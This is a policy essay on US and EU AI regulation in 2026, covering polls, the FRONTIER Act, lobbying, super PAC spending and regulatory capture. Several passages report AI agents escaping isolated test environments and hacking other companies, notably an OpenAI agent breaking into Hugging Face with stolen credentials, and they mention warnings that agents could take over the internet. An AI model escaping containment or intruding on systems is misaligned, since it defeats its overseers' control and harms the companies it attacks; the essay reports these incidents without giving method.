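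The November midterm elections seemed to suggest otherwise. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, cites an exit poll with the same 56 per cent total but says the question covered "AI and data centers". The difference affects how well the figure supports a claim that voters want safety rules.

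The gap between 6 per cent and 56 comes from the different questions, so it is not evidence that concern rose by that much. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor but has to choose when given a list of top issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Sampling error explains little of the gap, since NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) puts the margin of error for a survey of this kind, with tens of thousands of respondents, at 0.6 points.

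Data centres are also a poor stand-in for frontier AI. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose a data centre near them. But a legislator can satisfy those voters with a law about electricity bills, without addressing how models are tested.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. Because this tally covers only losers, it doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose their seats than other House Republicans. Republicans were also losing seats for several reasons at once, and about four in ten voters in the AP poll said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. Newsweek also reports that 60 per cent of defeated Republican senators had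 booster scores, but the correct figure is 40 per cent (two of five).

Politicians may still conclude that AI is politically dangerous to them, whether or not the data support it. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republican Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor" around the neck of Ohio's Jon Husted before he lost. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to data centre permits and still lost. Fear of voters can make politicians commit to acting, but in these cases the concern was data centres rather than AI itself.

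Public opinion is also slow to become federal law because neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of it. By Newsweek's scores, Republicans and Democrats in Congress are close together on AI safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres. That agreement makes a bipartisan safety law easier to imagine, but it also gives candidates less to gain by campaigning on one, since they cannot easily use it to attack the other party.

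### Congress in 2026

As of early December 2026, the most favourable answer on the checklist is the one for initiative. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of a broad AI package on 4 June, before the summer's best-known AI incident. They then split it into separate bills so that it would not have to pass through as many as eight House committees as a single text. This work suggests that they want a law, and it also supports a fairly high score for analysis.

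Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. He called it "a frustratingly slow process." Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill come to the floor.

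When a bill clears a committee, that is evidence of the committee's willingness to act, but the Speaker and the majority leadership decide what reaches the floor. On 16 September, Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a planned recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House did not return until November. This was partly due to the election calendar rather than hostility to the safeguards, but the effect is the same for a bill with a deadline. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

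The evidence on mobilisation is mixed. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, which is a start in a chamber of 435 members. Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. How firmly the companies support these measures, and what they spend on elections meanwhile, are separate questions.

Agreement on a remedy is weaker than the number of bills suggests. Crowell & Moring list proposals that rest on quite different ideas of what is wrong:

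- The FRONTIER Act relies on reporting, outside verification and emergency orders.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.
- Ted Lieu plans to require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.
- Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by the federal standards institute, NIST.
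- Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking.

Some of these proposals could fit into one law, but others conflict. A legislator who thinks AI development should stop has little reason to vote for a licensing scheme that lets it continue. The Social Security stalemate was somewhat similar, in that people broadly agreed something was wrong but no remedy had enough support. AI bills are newer, though, and their sponsors have less invested in them.

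After the midterms, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so their leaders will choose which AI bills get a vote. President Trump can still veto whatever passes, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits and the costs that data centres impose on electricity customers, which exceeded both the 60-vote and two-thirds thresholds. But the vote was procedural and the bill also rewrites federal permitting, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same senators would override a veto on frontier safety.

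Trump's position has shifted. In September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump may be gradually opening to regulation, with one lapse, or may be saying different things to different audiences. Trump did not name a bill in any of these remarks, and so could easily reverse them. On the checklist, the president counts as uncommitted, leaning towards no.

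On money the FRONTIER Act scores low, since it authorises none for its new office.

These answers suggest that Congress has some determined members but not a sufficient set of committed decision makers, so the FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law before January 2027. A narrower measure has a better chance in 2027, perhaps one on incident reporting, where several of the competing proposals overlap. If the full Act passes in December, the scoring was wrong, most likely because it underestimated how quickly leaders can move a bill once they decide to.

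### Policy windows and the Hugging Face incident

Scores can change suddenly. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of how this happens. It describes three streams that run mostly independently. People notice problems, specialists work on remedies, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of government gives advocates the chance to join the three, and those with a remedy ready can use it. The window closes when attention moves on, when people feel the problem has been dealt with, or when the officials who cared leave.

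An incident disclosed in the summer of 2026 tested governments' willingness to act. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. At first neither company realised it was happening. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

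| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish their discussion draft | 47 before |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | 0 |
| 23 July | The FRONTIER Act is before the House | 2 after |
| September | California's Attorney General announces an investigation and subpoenas OpenAI | 42 or more after |
| 16 September | 107 House Democrats ask for a vote on AI safeguards | 57 after |
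| 3 November | Midterm elections | 105 after |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 after |

The bill was introduced two days after the announcement, but the draft had already been public for weeks, so this was not an unusually fast response. Inferring political will from the date of introduction would be a mistake here, which is why the checklist includes questions about who began the work and when. The case does fit Kingdon's account in that a remedy was ready when the problem arose.

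The political stream did not join the problem and policy streams. Four months later, an official who could act without anyone else's vote had investigated and sued, while the House had spent much of the autumn in recess. OpenAI says it published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, which are changes a company can make or reverse on its own.

The incident did not transform public opinion either. In February, five months before it, 63 per cent of US adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64 per cent, although the two polls are not strictly comparable because Pew offered a "not sure" option. Quinnipiac's results are easier to compare because it repeated its own question. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more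 harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change small enough to be noise.

The crisis may have been too mild. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, has suggested that effective AI governance may come only after a crisis. The Hugging Face case is consistent with that view, since no one died and Congress passed nothing, but it cannot confirm it. A worse incident might lead to a law, a panicked ban, or a fight over blame. Brinkerhoff reports that some researchers on reform think shocks offer the best moment for change, while others find that reforms do better under stable conditions.

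A shock is useful to people with a proposal if they already have a bill, a budget estimate and a list of likely votes. Timing also matters. A crisis in late July of an election year came when the House was about to campaign, whereas the change of control in January is an opportunity with a known date.

### Enforcement as the harder test

Enforcing a rule is better evidence of a government's commitment than voting for it. A vote can please almost everyone because nobody has yet lost anything by it, but a government that enforces the rule has to name a company, face an expensive legal defence and accept that it may drive investment away. The clearest American example of the year came from California.

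Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

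According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit relies on general legal grounds, namely public nuisance and a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Neither that account nor the Associated Press report mentions SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency law, which had been in force for more than six months when the incident happened. The suit is therefore good evidence that California's Attorney General will act against a frontier developer, but it is not yet evidence that SB 53 works. It also shows that officials with broad older powers may not need to wait for a specialised statute. However, a judge now has to decide whether testing a model carelessly can be a public nuisance, a question that a well-drafted AI law could have settled in advance.

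Suing was a risk for California, which depends so heavily on the AI industry that it has plenty of reason to leave it alone. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. But suing an AI company may be good politics for an elected Attorney General, since 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Bonta was also not taking the risk alone, because at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

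The better sign of will is that the state followed its September investigation and subpoena with a lawsuit two months later, after, by its account, OpenAI had not answered detailed questions. That earns a good mark for continuity so far, but a quick settlement with no change in how OpenAI tests its models would lower it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and a different officeholder brought this case, so the claim that "California is willing to regulate AI" is too loose to score.

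In Europe the equivalent step was still only a plan in early December. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg story of 4 December, reported that the European Commission intended to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since 2 August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A leaked plan to use those powers deserves a lower score than a filed case, and an analyst can revise the score once the Commission opens an investigation or the month ends without one. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. If the Commission drops the matter for that reason, the missing condition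 would be legal authority, which more political pressure on the same officials would not supply.

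## Lobbying and campaign spending by AI companies, and what counters them

An analyst who has scored officials' political will also has to estimate how the companies they might regulate will affect it. Eleven large technology and AI companies and their leading trade associations spent $41 million on lobbying the US federal government between January and June 2026, according to *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), the political reform group Issue One's review of disclosure filings. Two rival networks of AI-funded political groups spent at least $117 million over the election cycle. How much this spending changes a proposal's chances depends on how the influence works.

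### How companies resist a rule

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $100 million each and is worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $3 billion and the companies lose $500 million, so the rule is well worth having. But hardly anyone will write to a senator over $10, especially since people who don't write get the same benefit. Each company, however, will readily pay lobbyists $2 million to save $100 million.

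In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that a law whose costs fall on a few companies and whose benefits reach everyone usually needs a "policy entrepreneur", someone who can rouse the public, often after a scandal. Where a few companies gain and everyone else loses a little, Wilson expected the companies to get their way with little opposition. By this reasoning, a frontier safety law needs a policy entrepreneur, while developers should find it easy to win a federal law cancelling state AI rules.

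Companies can influence policy more easily when voters aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Managers usually won, because voters ignored the subject and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Once voters cared about an issue, that expertise gave managers less influence.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already agree with them, so they don't have to change anyone's mind. They give busy members of Congress research, draft text and tactical advice, which lets the members get more done on the issues the lobbyists care about. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, who don't need persuading. It also means that an analyst who looks only for changed votes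 will miss most of the effect, because lobbying mainly changes which bills legislators have time to work on.

Before a bill exists, companies can set the agenda by influencing which problems legislators think they need to solve. If a hearing is spent discussing how to beat China, for example, legislators aren't working on an audit requirement. Later, campaign money can unseat a legislator and make colleagues worry about being next. It may cause that worry even if it is unspent, because candidates can know it is available. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) publicly described one such reserve.

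Companies that lose in the states can still ask Congress for preemption, meaning a single federal law that would override many states' laws on the same subject.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

The most direct study of how AI companies influence policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad law that legislators would have written anyway is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied heavily for.

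Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees, most of them American, were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industry influences policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

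| Kind of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university labs that depend on companies' computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
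| Status | 7 | Legislators deferring to famous chief executives |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Flooding officials with material | 1 | Many company comments on federal guidance about AI risk |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Some said companies that support regulation may have mixed motives. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law, so that it would have few new expenses while its competitors had to catch up.

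These counts record which kinds of influence informed outsiders noticed, not how much each kind changed a law. Showing interviewees a list probably also prompted some of their answers. Few interviewees thought donations mattered yet, though one expected that they would. That finding is now dated, because the large AI campaign funds appeared the following year.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that companies gain control of regulators by supplying most of the technical information. They gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 federal AI policy notices, discarded very short ones and mass mailings, and extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

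So industry does not seem to get its way through public comments alone. But Tran and colleagues could not observe what companies tell officials in private meetings, and an agency can cite a comment without acting on it. They report a separate study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed news coverage around large international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The university compares these methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are a good source for identifying such methods but not for measuring how often they succeed, because reporters have little reason to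 write about lobbying that failed.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter. Meta usually reports the most. In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent record amounts that quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists their filings. Apple also set a record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

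Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives second-quarter lobbying figures for Google and Microsoft, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives Amazon's. Most of the earlier figures used for comparison come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026 | Comparison |
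|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July–September) | $7.1 million in January–March |
| Amazon | $4.36 million (April–June) | $4.4 million in January–March |
| Google | $3.57 million (April–June) | $2.9 million in January–March |
| Apple | $3.1 million (July–September) | The company's highest ever |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million (April–June) | About $2.4 million in January–March |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million (July–September) | $1.25 million in April–June |
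| Anthropic | $2.11 million (July–September) | $1.6 million in January–March |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million (July–September) | $1.0 million in January–March |

Totals from different sources do not always match. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a government watchdog group, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but their three filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO probably counted something extra, such as separate filings by outside lobbying firms. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but these cannot explain it, because they affect what each company reports and not the sum of the three reports. Similarly, Issue One reports that Google's parent company spent $5.3 million in the second quarter, well above the figure for Google in the table. Comparisons over time are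 reliable only when both numbers come from the same count.

These totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, including child safety and energy for Meta and tariffs for Apple. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts only AI-related work and estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025.

The totals also don't separate lobbying for regulation from lobbying against it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the lobbying effort was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But Anthropic has lobbied for a regulatory bill of its own, and its total combines that spending with its spending on export controls.

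For someone trying to pass a proposal, the number of lobbyists may matter more than the amount spent. Six companies employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a legislator friendly to the companies can draw on these lobbyists' labour, while a safety campaign with four staff cannot offer its allies much help.

### The push to override state laws

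Companies have a reasonable argument for federal preemption of state AI laws, since following different rules in many states costs money. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May 2026 of a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Critics reply that a federal law could weaken stronger state protections. If Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place, companies will have a uniform standard with very few requirements.

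In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Minkin (2025) calculated in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* that eight big technology and AI companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, though this figure covers their lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on 1 July 2025.

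Wilson's scheme would have predicted the opposite result. The ban failed partly because it would have taken powers from state attorneys general, governors and legislators, who were angry and, unlike a scattered public, organised. It had also become news, so business no longer had the quiet that Culpepper thought it needs. The margin exaggerates the opposition, though, because a late compromise had collapsed and senators who had promoted the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they could see that it would lose.

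Supporters tried again that autumn. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the industry's main campaign fund, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress again declined, and NOTUS (2026) attributes the year's two failures to opposition in both parties.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened some states' broadband grants. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself. As Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the May panel, Congress has the authority to preempt state laws. But an order can make passing a law more expensive and more difficult for a state. The White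 House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state Senate.

By late 2026, Congress was arguing less about whether to override state laws than about what to give in exchange. The FRONTIER Act preempts some new state duties and creates federal ones. Delay probably helps the states, because each new law adds residents and officials who would object to losing it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another group on the May panel, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets".

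### What campaign money did in the 2026 midterms

Much of the election spending went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates directly. Leading the Future supports light federal regulation. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, supports stricter rules.

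According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the AI industry's political network, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85 per cent) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Its rival, Public First, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won.

Those rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, the expected number of wins without its help would be 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42, slightly more than it actually got. Public First spent about $3.7 million per candidate, compared with roughly $1.1 million for Leading the Future, which suggests that Public First took on harder races,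 but its ten wins are just as hard to interpret without knowing each candidate's chances beforehand.

Giving to safe candidates can still make sense for a donor who wants access rather than a different winner. A federal law needs the approval of both chambers and the president, so an industry that would be content with no law needs enough allies in only one of the three to block a bill. However, a donation does not guarantee that the recipient will side with the donor. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

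Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, ran in one of the two races that attracted most of the attention, the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Bores came a close second, although the groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

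Opponents of regulation gained little from the result either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash to them caused most of his rise. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and nearly $19 million of advertising in support of Bores must have helped too.

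In South Carolina, an offshoot of Leading the Future called Building the Future spent heavily in the last weeks of the campaign to save the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts the candidates it supports, because Republicans lost all over the country. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually does badly in midterms and that voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. The money probably went to Graham because her seat was already in danger.

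The two races are poor evidence about whether AI money wins elections. In Manhattan, both finalists supported AI regulation and both sides had plenty of money. In South Carolina, the national swing alone could explain the result.

Donors' reactions are more informative. After the Bores race, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million gift amid protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway said there would be no more donations. According to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had pledged to its own political groups and would not explain why. These donors seem to have decided that the money was helping them less than they had hoped, or hurting them more than they had expected.

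State legislators may have drawn a different lesson, that sponsoring an AI law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising. Nobody can count the bills they didn't write for that reason. But Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, will both enter Congress in January.

### Why the spending figures conflict

Published figures for Leading the Future range from nothing to $140 million, mostly because they answer different questions.

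| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that donors had committed, some of which never arrived |
| $125 million | What the network said it raised in the second half of 2025, including its nonprofits |
| $51 million | New money in the filings of its three super PACs for the same six months |
| $54 million | Spending on the midterms by Bloomberg's count |
| $37.3 million | Its independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a candidate, in one tracker |
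| $0 | Independent expenditures by the lead committee alone, as of June 2026 |

The $51 million figure is the combined receipts of three committees, minus transfers between them. NOTUS gives receipts of $50.3 million for the lead committee, $5.5 million for its affiliate Think Big and about $5.25 million for another affiliate, American Mission. These add up to roughly $61 million, but that total includes $10 million twice, because the lead committee passed it to the other two.

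The same transfers explain the zero in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), since the affiliates buy the advertisements. The $37.3 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White's publication. Bloomberg's higher number may include other kinds of spending or spending up to a later date.

Figures for single races differ too. Public First's support for Bores is $13 million counting only its Democratic committee, but $15 million in Bloomberg's report. For South Carolina, Bloomberg reports $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $4.8 million through two campaign arms. The most likely reasons are that the counts stopped on different days or covered different committees. None of these gaps changes the argument here, but a figure is useful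 only with its date and committee.

### An industry that disagrees with itself

Public First outspent Leading the Future in the midterms, and Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's parent organisation, half of the $80 million the organisation said it had raised by June. This spending contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

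Anthropic has also written a bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft that company representatives had shown to members of Congress by October 2026. It would require frontier developers to test their models, publish findings and undergo periodic evaluation by outsiders registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

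Under the bill, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's.

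Mother Jones objects that Anthropic's draft bill sets a very high threshold, leaves out harms such as fraud, and concentrates power in one agency while blocking stronger state rules. The criticism of the threshold applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. Anthropic's draft is weaker mainly in its procedures. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order directly and requires the under secretary to license evaluators instead of only registering them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

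Company leaders have gone further in public. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, warning that a group of AI agents could take control of the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

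David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. This is the classic charge, from the economist George Stigler, that established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. It should be taken seriously, because Anthropic would have helped to write rules that it already largely follows and that rivals with smaller safety teams would find more expensive.

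But under Wei and colleagues' definition, the charge requires an outcome that harms the public, and so far Congress has passed nothing. Parts of the plan also fit the theory badly. A compulsory wait after each big advance would set back the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up. If Anthropic's bill ever did benefit Anthropic and harm the public, the most likely cause would be the clause overriding state law.

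People who allege regulatory capture can have their own interests. The post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging regulatory capture to stop regulation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help. Sacks could still be right, but the text of a bill is better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives.

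### Should companies help write the rules?

In April, Chalfant (2026) put the question to three people in *Debatable*. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, said that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He argued that companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so officials should collect information from them but draft the rules themselves.

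Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate a technology without working closely with its builders, because the rules would be obsolete before anyone finished writing them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argued that governments know so little about AI that they often do not know what to ask. He said they therefore need the industry's help now but should reduce that dependence as fast as they can.

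Hauser and Leamer disagree less than their language suggests. Hauser wants the government to hear from companies, and Leamer says that academics, analysts and voters have a role too. They differ over who should write the policy, and the answer depends largely on whether officials can check what companies tell them. A former congressional staffer told Wei about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. A committee needs its own specialists to separate the two, or it has to accept or reject the testimony as a whole.

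A sensible compromise is for public officials to write the first draft, then ask companies for data and for comments on the published text. One of Wei's interviewees thought the earliest stage, before anyone has drafted a proposal, may matter most, and that is when outsiders usually have the least access. The White House accord of September 2026 shows how companies could influence a law at that stage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". If Congress later bases a law on those commitments, the companies will have set its terms without lobbying for them.

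### What counters the spending

Public attention has the best record of countering industry lobbying and spending. The Senate removed the preemption ban once it had become a public fight, and by November, Leading the Future had largely retreated to safe seats. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear angry voters far more than the industry's money. But attention fades. People also take more interest in a data centre down the road than in the rules for licensing an auditor, and a law's details often depend on agency consultations that few voters hear about. Advocates should therefore try to settle as much as possible in the statute while the public is paying attention.

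Rival groups have matched the spending of the industry's network, which most public interest campaigns don't manage, but there is little evidence that this changed election results. Public First spent more than $1.6 million and helped Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win a close primary, but Bores, the candidate it spent the most on, lost. It may have had more effect by showing politicians that supporters of AI rules can also pay for advertisements. The campaign depends heavily on money from one AI company, Anthropic. Public First opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, and Anthropic took much the same position in June. If Anthropic accepts a weaker federal law than its allies want, the campaign could lose its main donor when it most needs the money.

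Alliances with companies that accept rules have worked at least once. California passed SB 53 in 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement, after the bill's sponsor had narrowed the approach of the vetoed SB 1047. When one AI company supports a rule, it is harder for the others to claim that the rule is impossible to follow. But it is hard to tell whether a company's support is real. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) gives the same impression. Large donations and published bill text are better evidence of support than speeches, and advocates should ask in advance which clauses an ally would abandon.

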